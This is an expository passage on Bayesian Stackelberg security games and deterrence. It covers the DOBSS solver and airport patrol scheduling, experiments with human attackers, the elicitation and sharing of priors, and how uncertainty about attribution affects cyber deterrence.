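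With one type of follower, the leader can find its best commitment by considering each of the follower's actions in turn. For each action, it works out the best odds that would make the follower choose that action, then keeps the best result. Each step is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers solve these quickly.

With several types, the leader has to consider every combination of responses. The deterrence game had only two combinations, because the protected type always attacks. With 4 houses and 14 types of robber, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that finding the best commitment against several types is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. In many cases, even finding a commitment close to the best is hard.

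### How DOBSS works

Paruchuri and colleagues' algorithm is called DOBSS, short for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver. It keeps the separate matrices instead of merging them into one huge table. This loses nothing, because each type's choice affects only that type's share of the leader's payoff. The algorithm sets up one optimisation problem with three kinds of unknown:

- the probability x of each of the leader's actions
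- for each type, a switch q for each action, equal to 1 for the action that the type chooses and 0 for the others
- for each type, a number a, the highest payoff that the type can get against the leader's odds

The condition that ties them together, for every type and every action, is

0 ≤ a − (the type's expected payoff from the action) ≤ (1 − q) × M,

where M is a very large number. The left side requires a to be at least as high as the payoff from every action. If q = 1, the right side is zero, so the chosen action must yield exactly a and is therefore a best response. If q = 0, the right side is so large that it imposes no limit.

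The leader's payoff contains products of x and q, which a linear program cannot include. DOBSS replaces each product with a single new variable and adds conditions that keep the new variables consistent. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some unknowns must be 0 or 1. Standard software solves it by branch and bound, which fixes some of the 0-or-1 unknowns, calculates an upper limit on the leader's payoff across all settings of the rest, and discards all those combinations if the limit is below the best payoff found so far.

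In the deterrence game with p = 1/4 and k = 1, setting the exposed type's switch to "hold back" requires r to be at least 1/1000. The deterrer's payoff is then −0.75 − 0.5r, so the best choice is r = 1/1000, which gives −0.7505. Setting the switch to "attack" requires r to be at most 1/1000, and the deterrer's best payoff is −1, at r = 0. The program therefore returns r = 1/1000, the same commitment found earlier by hand.

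For 4 houses, 14 types and patrols of 2 houses, DOBSS needs only 56 switches. In the worst case it still has to examine every combination, but it seldom does. The method of solving one linear program per combination always does. Paruchuri and colleagues ran both on 20 random games of each size, with a limit of 30 minutes per game:

| Houses | One program per combination | DOBSS with 14 types |
|---|---|---|
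| 2 | 14 types in about 1,000 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | Up to 7 types | Under 10 seconds |
| 4 | Up to 5 types | Within 400 seconds |

They also tested an approximate method, ASAP. On games with 5 to 7 houses, ASAP took 62 percent longer than DOBSS on average. It also often wrongly reported that no solution existed, including in about a fifth of cases with 7 houses. Another method computed the best equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose at the same time. With 4 houses, the leader's payoff from that equilibrium was almost 8 percent lower than from the best commitment.

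### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a scheduling program built on DOBSS that Los Angeles International Airport has used since August 2007. ARMOR randomly chooses when and where police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals the dog patrols visit. The odds are uneven because they reflect what each type of attacker would gain or lose at each target. Staff can adjust or override the schedule to suit local conditions, though each change moves the patrols away from the computed odds.

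The deployment showed that police could work with such a schedule, but it is hard to tell whether the schedule prevented attacks, because serious attacks on any one airport are too rare to compare before and after. ARMOR also works by denial rather than by threat of retaliation, since an attacker who meets a checkpoint is stopped there.

### Experiments with human attackers

DOBSS assumes that every attacker knows the odds and always picks the best response, but people do neither reliably. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) describes a method called COBRA that allows for both errors. People who have seen little of a patrol pattern tend to think the options are closer to equally likely than they are, so COBRA shifts the attacker's estimate toward equal odds. People also sometimes accept an option slightly worse than the best, so COBRA plans for the most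 damaging choice among those the attacker might find good enough.

In the experiment, 218 people played 2,960 games as attackers. The games used four settings based on the airport's security, and each player had one of four levels of information about the defender's pattern. Of the six methods compared, the one that allowed for both errors earned the defender significantly more.

Pita, Yang and colleagues name BRQR as a second leading model. It assumes quantal response, meaning that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so. In one simple version, people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option that is better by 1, and about 7.4 times as likely to choose one that is better by 2.

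The 1-in-1,000 commitment leaves the exposed type exactly indifferent, so under this version of quantal response that type would attack half the time. At p = 1/4 and k = 1, the deterrer's payoff would be about −1. Raising the commitment to 1 in 100 reduces the exposed type's attacks to about 1 in 8,000 cases, so this small safety margin removes nearly all the danger from human error.

The tendency to shift estimates toward even odds would help this deterrer. If an adversary gives 10 percent weight to even odds, it treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of retaliation as about 5 percent. On the scale of exposure used above, that would deter every adversary with λ above 0.02. But the experiments concerned patrols, and they do not show that people overrate a tiny chance of catastrophe in this way.

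Later trials gave conflicting results on how best to allow for error. A method called MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from its best response, in proportion to how much the attacker loses by departing. It does this without predicting the attacker's choices. In its main test, 253 people played 5,956 games, seeing the defender's pattern fully, partly or not at all, and MATCH did better than BRQR. In 2013 Thanh Nguyen and colleagues reported tests of a revised BRQR that reflects how people weigh a target's protection, reward and penalty. In these tests, 547 people played 11,102 games, and the revised model beat MATCH. Security intelligence experts chose more rationally than online volunteers, but even against them the revised model beat a defence designed for perfectly rational attackers.

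### After DOBSS

Faster exact solvers soon overtook DOBSS. One, HBGS, divides the types into smaller groups, solves those first, and uses the results to rule out combinations in the full game. Its designers wanted to schedule the US Federal Air Marshals across all their flights, a problem far too large for earlier programs. Another solver, HUNTER, also handles payoffs that vary continuously, as exposure does on the scale from 0 to 1, and mistakes the defender makes in carrying out its plan or the attacker makes in observing it. By 2023, for some games against attackers with a bias toward equal odds, heuristic search found better solutions than mixed-integer programs and scaled better to large games.

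Researchers now more often study what happens when the solver's assumptions fail. DOBSS relies on the usual convention that an indifferent attacker does what the defender prefers. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) examines the stability of commitments that rest on this convention. Jiarui Gan and colleagues' robust Stackelberg equilibrium drops the convention and protects the defender against any response that is nearly best for the attacker.

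*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) studies a leader that has to learn about its followers because it doesn't start with a reliable list of types and probabilities. Its algorithm groups commitments by how each type would respond, as the older methods did. After each stage, it keeps a smaller set of commitments that still contains one of the best. This suits a police force that meets intruders every week, but a government deterring a nuclear attack cannot safely learn by trying out weaker threats and seeing who attacks.

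## When the prior is wrong or not shared

A government must estimate p, the probability that retaliation would hurt its adversary, without being able to experiment. It can draw on past behaviour, intelligence and expert judgement, but any of these can mislead it. The adversary may also misjudge the government's estimate, which in this game can matter more than whether the estimate is right.

### Where a value of p comes from

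Bayes' rule is simplest in odds form. If p is 0.6, the odds that the adversary is exposed are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. New evidence multiplies these odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the adversary is exposed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the adversary is protected. If exposed adversaries hold back, the deterrer should be firm when the updated odds are above k, the deterrer's loss from wasted retaliation.

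Past behaviour helps the deterrer tell the two types apart only if they would have behaved differently. Suppose the deterrer starts with p, the probability that the adversary is exposed, at 0.5, and the adversary has attacked once before. A protected adversary would have attacked in any case, but an exposed one only if it expected a bluff. If the deterrer thinks an exposed adversary had a 50 percent chance of expecting a bluff, the likelihood ratio is 1/2 and p falls to 1/3. If the deterrer was plainly bluffing at the time, both types would have attacked and p stays at 0.5.

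Such evidence also goes out of date because adversaries build defences, and in cyberwarfare this can happen suddenly. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, a RAND Corporation working paper, note that cyberweapons rely largely on undiscovered software flaws. One patch can therefore protect an adversary that was previously exposed.

Intelligence agencies often express probabilities in words, so the deterrer has to guess the numbers. A 1951 American estimate used the phrase "a serious possibility" for a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that wrote it, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. With k = 1, the prior threshold p* is 1/2, which is inside that range, so the phrase would not help a deterrer decide whether to be firm.

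Vonk refers analysts to guidelines by Mikkola and colleagues on getting numbers from experts. One long-established technique uses a probability wheel, a disc with a red sector whose size the interviewer can change. The interviewer and the expert first agree on what counts as exposed, for example losing half the national electricity supply to a retaliatory strike. The expert then chooses between two imaginary bets with the same prize. One pays if the adversary is exposed, the other if the spinner stops on red. The interviewer enlarges the red sector if the expert prefers to bet on the adversary, shrinks it if the expert prefers the wheel, and asks again until the expert has no preference. The red share of the wheel is then the expert's p. The interviewer can repeat the exercise for "protected" and check that the two probabilities add up to 1. With several experts, the interviewer can use the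 IDEA protocol, in which each expert gives a private estimate, discusses the differences with the others, and gives a second private estimate. The organiser then averages the second set.

Using the wheel avoids vague words but doesn't correct the expert's errors. People's estimates stay too close to the first number they see. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1974 by spinning a rigged wheel of fortune and then asking volunteers what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 percent among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. An interviewer who starts with half the disc red may therefore get answers near one half, which is the threshold if k = 1.

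People are also too sure of their estimates. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98 percent sure contained the right answer, and about 40 percent of the ranges missed it. Whoever combines the estimates can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but few test questions exist about whether a state could withstand retaliation. Averaging does not correct an error that the experts share, such as the one intelligence agencies in several countries made about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

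### Testing the decision against error

The analyst should therefore ask how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. If exposed adversaries hold back, being firm beats bluffing by

(1 + k)(p − p*),

which is the margin from the simultaneous game in another form. An error costs nothing if the estimate is on the same side of p* as the truth. If it is on the other side, the deterrer loses 1 + k times the distance between the truth and p*. The size of the error is irrelevant, so when the truth is 0.4 and k = 1, a deterrer that believes 0.51 loses as much as one that believes 0.9.

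| Deterrer's payoff, k = 1 | True p = 0.4 | True p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, exposed type holds back | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bluffs, exposed type holds back | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Bluffs, exposed type attacks | −1 | −1 |
| Firm, exposed type attacks | −401.2 | −600.8 |

Suppose the deterrer believes p is 0.6 when it is 0.4. It is firm and gets −0.8, which is 0.2 less than the −0.6 it would have got by bluffing against exposed adversaries that hold back. But if both sides had known that p was 0.4, the exposed type would have attacked and the deterrer would have got −1, so the mistake leaves it 0.2 better off than in that case. The opposite mistake is worse. If everyone knows that the deterrer believes p is 0.4 when it is 0.6, the deterrer bluffs, both types attack, and it gets −1 instead of −0.2.

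This is no reason to inflate estimates, because a decision-maker who knows the figure is inflated will not act on it. The benefit also comes entirely from the doubtful payoff of 1 for unused resolve. Without that payoff, the firm deterrer would get −1.2 when the true p is 0.4, which is worse than bluffing and being attacked by every type of adversary.

Errors about how exposed adversaries will behave are much more dangerous than errors about how many there are. At k = 1, reducing p from 0.6 to 0.4 lowers the margin for being firm from 0.2 to −0.2. With p still at 0.6, raising the chance that an exposed adversary attacks from 0 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the margin from 0.2 to −0.4.

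The same test applies to the cost k. If the experts put p between 0.55 and 0.7, the deterrer can be firm with some confidence when k = 1. But if k might be 1.5, p* could be 0.6, which is inside the experts' range, so their estimates no longer settle whether to be firm.

### What the adversary thinks the deterrer believes

Now suppose that the deterrer's estimate rests on a secret report and is either 0.6 or 0.4, with k = 1 as before. If exposed adversaries hold back, a deterrer whose estimate is 0.6 is firm and one whose estimate is 0.4 bluffs. An exposed adversary cannot tell which it faces, so it holds back if there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is 0.6 and the deterrer will therefore retaliate. In that case each side's plan is a best response to the other's, so the plans form an equilibrium. The deterrer whose estimate is 0.4 then expects −0.6, instead of the −1 it would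 get if the adversary knew its estimate.

The favourable report can be rare. Suppose it comes 1 time in 100 and raises the estimated probability that the adversary is exposed to 0.6, and the estimate is 0.4 the other 99 times. The prior is then 0.402, well below p*. An exposed adversary knows its own type, so it considers the favourable report slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.6/0.402, or about 1.5 percent. That is 15 times the probability needed to deter it.

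Secret intelligence was useless below the threshold in the earlier example because the adversary did not know that the deterrer might have it. Here the adversary knows that a favourable report is possible, which is enough to make the intelligence useful.

The collapse of deterrence below p* thus depends on what the adversary knows about the deterrer's estimate. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The exposed type attacks if a prior below p* is common knowledge, but it would also attack if it were only nearly certain that the deterrer's estimate was below p*. A deterrer in this position has good reason to keep its assessment secret, since a leaked document concluding that the adversary is probably protected could be enough to make an exposed adversary attack.

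Doubts about beliefs can also hurt a deterrer that is above the threshold. With an estimate of 0.6, it is firm only if it puts the probability that an exposed adversary attacks below 1 in 3,000. Suppose it sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an adversary has wrongly become certain that the deterrer's estimate is 0.4. That adversary would attack, so the deterrer prefers to bluff, even though it is right about p and right that its threat would work on an adversary that believed it. Announcing its estimate would not be enough to fix this, because a deterrer that believed 0.4 would announce the same thing. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010), however, concludes that even cheap talk can affect perceptions of an adversary's intentions in crises where a threatened state can do more than back down or stand firm.

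Second-order probabilities (probabilities of probabilities) need care in such games. *A Note on Second Order Probabilities in the Traditional Deterrence Game* (Carlson and Dacey, 2010) raises a methodological problem with applying that game when both sides have private information, and suggests that the problem may affect the status of the conclusions drawn from it. In the game here, a deterrer that thinks the true share is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 can use the average, 0.5, for its own decision, because its expected payoff is linear in p. An adversary cannot average the deterrer's possible estimates in the same way. In the example above, the average is 0.402, and a deterrer that held that estimate would certainly bluff. But the real deterrer retaliates at least 1 time in 100, so an exposed adversary that worked from the average would attack when it should hold back.

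### An adversary that is wrong about itself

Harsanyi's construction assumes that all players share one prior and that each knows its own type. The last version of the deterrence game in Vonk's thesis, a causal Bayesian game, drops both assumptions. Two causal diagrams replace the two types, one with the exposed adversary's payoffs and the other with the protected adversary's. Each player has its own probabilities for the diagrams and its own beliefs about the other player's probabilities.

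The deterrer gives each diagram a probability of 1/2 and thinks the attacker is equally likely to believe in either. The attacker is certain that the second diagram is correct and that retaliation would therefore hardly hurt it. Vonk reports the same firm and bluffing equilibria as in the game with types.

In the firm equilibrium, an attack should come only under the second diagram, so the deterrer expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. But an attacker that is certain it is protected will attack. If it is right, the deterrer gets −1. If it is wrong, the payoffs of the first diagram apply and each side loses 1,000. This catastrophe could not happen in the firm equilibrium of the earlier game because we assumed that an adversary always knows whether it is protected.

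A government that trusts its missile defences may not be sure that they will work. Suppose it is certain that an attack would bring retaliation and thinks its defences will work with probability s. Its expected payoff is −1000(1 − s) from attacking and −1 from holding back, so it attacks only if s is above 0.999. Vonk's attacker is dangerous because it is completely confident, but an adversary that is 99 percent sure of its defences still holds back.

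In Vonk's notation, the attacker is sure that the deterrer believes in the first diagram, but in the text, it thinks that the deterrer shares its own view. The attacker's choice is the same either way, since an adversary that feels protected attacks regardless of what it expects the deterrer to do. Vonk adds that analysts can elicit beliefs about beliefs with the same methods as ordinary priors, but that solving the resulting games may be too complex to be practical.

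### Should the two sides share a prior?

The main argument for a common prior, due to Harsanyi, is that two rational players with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so any difference in their probabilities must come from different information. The assumption also restrains the analyst, who could otherwise explain almost any war by giving each side whatever beliefs would produce it.

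Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are. A 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann makes the common prior assumption look even more demanding. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Yet governments often disagree in public, and their views do not seem to converge.

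There may also never have been a moment when the players held the prior, since two hostile states did not start out ignorant of their own types and then learn them. *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* argues that the prior stage of Aumann's model has no meaning if the model only describes the players' present beliefs about each other's beliefs, and that if the prior stage is real, the model is no longer Bayesian in the ordinary sense.

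Scholars of war have also argued over whether to assume a common prior. Smith and Stam modelled two nations whose different priors about which of them would win a war could lead them to fight. Fey and Ramsay (2006) accept that such models can be mathematically consistent but reject the claims about the limits of common priors that led Smith and Stam to drop the assumption. Smith and Stam (2006) defend their choice in a reply. An analyst who drops the assumption can still make some predictions, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* looks for results that hold without it.

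This dispute matters little for the deterrence game. Suppose the deterrer's prior is 0.6 and the adversary's is 0.4, and each side knows the other's figure but keeps its own. The adversary's figure has no effect, because the adversary knows its own type. The deterrer's figure is above p*, so the firm equilibrium exists. The common prior matters in this game only because it means the adversary knows what the deterrer believes.

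*Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) shows that the common prior assumption is "essentially irrelevant" to any result that depends on only finitely many layers of beliefs about beliefs, as long as the players' priors rule out the same possibilities. The collapse of deterrence below p* depends on two layers: what the deterrer believes about the adversary's type, and what the exposed adversary believes about that belief. An analyst should therefore put more effort into estimating those two beliefs than into deciding whether the two sides began with the same prior.

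### Doubt about who attacked

The deterrer has so far known whom to blame for an attack. In cyberwarfare it may not, and Baliga and colleagues distinguish three mistakes it can make:

- A false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party were simulating one.
- A detection failure. While the Stuxnet worm was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by its own people.
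- A misidentification. In 1998 the Pentagon at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

The deterrer may be unsure who attacked as well as what type the adversary is. In the game where it decides after the attack, suppose it gains b = 2 by punishing an exposed attacker and loses k = 1 by striking a protected one. If it is certain who attacked, it retaliates when the posterior probability of exposure, m, is at least 1/3. If it is only 80 percent sure that it has the right suspect, and would lose 1 by striking an innocent state, its expected payoff from retaliating is 0.8 × (3m − 1) − 0.2, so m has to be at least 5/12.

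The 80 percent is not a fixed property of the evidence. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, one of n potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack with probability γ, and attacker i takes its opportunity with probability aᵢ. A given piece of evidence appears with probability fᵢ if i attacked and f₀ if nobody did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that i is guilty is

γaᵢfᵢ / [n f₀ + γ Σ aⱼ(fⱼ − f₀)], with the sum running over all potential attackers j.

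Forensic specialists can estimate the f's from servers, code and coding style. The a's depend on how often each adversary attacks, which depends on how much retaliation it expects. So an expert cannot estimate the probability of guilt without also predicting how every suspect will behave.

### When better information weakens deterrence

Some improvements in evidence always help in this model, or at least do no harm. Fewer false alarms make the defender more willing to respond to a real attack. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can always identify who carried out the additional ones, or if detection improves independently of identification. Missing an attack can also be better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party.

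Other improvements backfire. In an invented example, Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack, and Israel takes 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia 50 percent. Two thirds of Israeli attacks look Israeli, and the rest go unnoticed. A third of Saudi attacks look Israeli, a third look Saudi and a third go unnoticed. An attack that looks Israeli is Israeli with a probability of 16/21, or about 76 percent, and one that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

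Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these attacks look Saudi. If both countries kept attacking at their old rates, an attack that looks Saudi would now be Saudi only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops retaliating against such attacks. Saudi Arabia, no longer afraid of retaliation, attacks at every opportunity. This lowers the probability that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli from 76 to 62 percent, so Iran stops retaliating against those as well. Israel then also attacks at every opportunity, and Iran never retaliates.

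Very precise evidence can also do harm, even with only one possible attacker. Suppose the attacker gains 1/3 from an attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least half sure that an attack took place. An alarm sounds after 3/4 of attacks, and 1/4 of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium the attacker takes 60 of 240 opportunities, which produces 45 true alarms and 45 false ones. The defender is therefore exactly half sure after an alarm, and it retaliates after two thirds of them.

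Now the defender discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks. Another half of attacks set off the ordinary alarm, and a quarter still go unnoticed. An alarm without the snippet is now weaker evidence, because a real attack might have contained the snippet. If attacks stayed at the old rate, the defender would ignore such alarms, and retaliating only when the snippet appears would be too rare to deter the attacker. Attacks therefore rise to 80 in 240. At that rate there are 40 true and 40 false alarms without the snippet, so the defender is again 50% sure that such an alarm signals a real attack.

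These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Better evidence that attackers don't know about can only help the defender. A defender can also limit the damage by committing to a policy in advance. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, an essay for general readers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends committing to retaliate more readily than the defender would otherwise choose after attacks with a clear origin, and less readily after ambiguous ones. It recommends directing the extra retaliation at the adversaries that respond most to threats, which may not be the most aggressive. A protected adversary doesn't respond to threats, so in the deterrence game this advice means concentrating on the exposed ones.

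The RAND model by Welburn and colleagues has one potential attacker, so the defender is uncertain only about whether an attack took place. The defender privately knows whether its retaliation would be strong or weak, and it can claim either without directly changing its payoff. Complete deterrence is impossible in the model. If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false and the defender would ignore them all, which would make attacking safe. Fully honest claims are also impossible, because one type of defender would always gain by imitating the other. Partly reliable claims can still help. In one example, they reduce the chance of an attack from 77 to 72 percent and raise the defender's payoff from −0.36 to −0.30.

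In another example, such claims raise the chance of an attack from 26 to 73 percent, yet the defender's payoff improves, though only slightly, from −0.260 to −0.249. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". When attacks are common, fewer alarms are false, so a retaliatory strike is less likely to be a mistake. The defender also gains because strong defenders, which recover 90 percent of the damage by retaliating, suffer about 48 percent of the additional attacks despite being only 32 percent of all defenders. But if each attack also did harm to other parties equal to just 3 percent of the defender's own loss, the additional attacks would do more harm than good overall.
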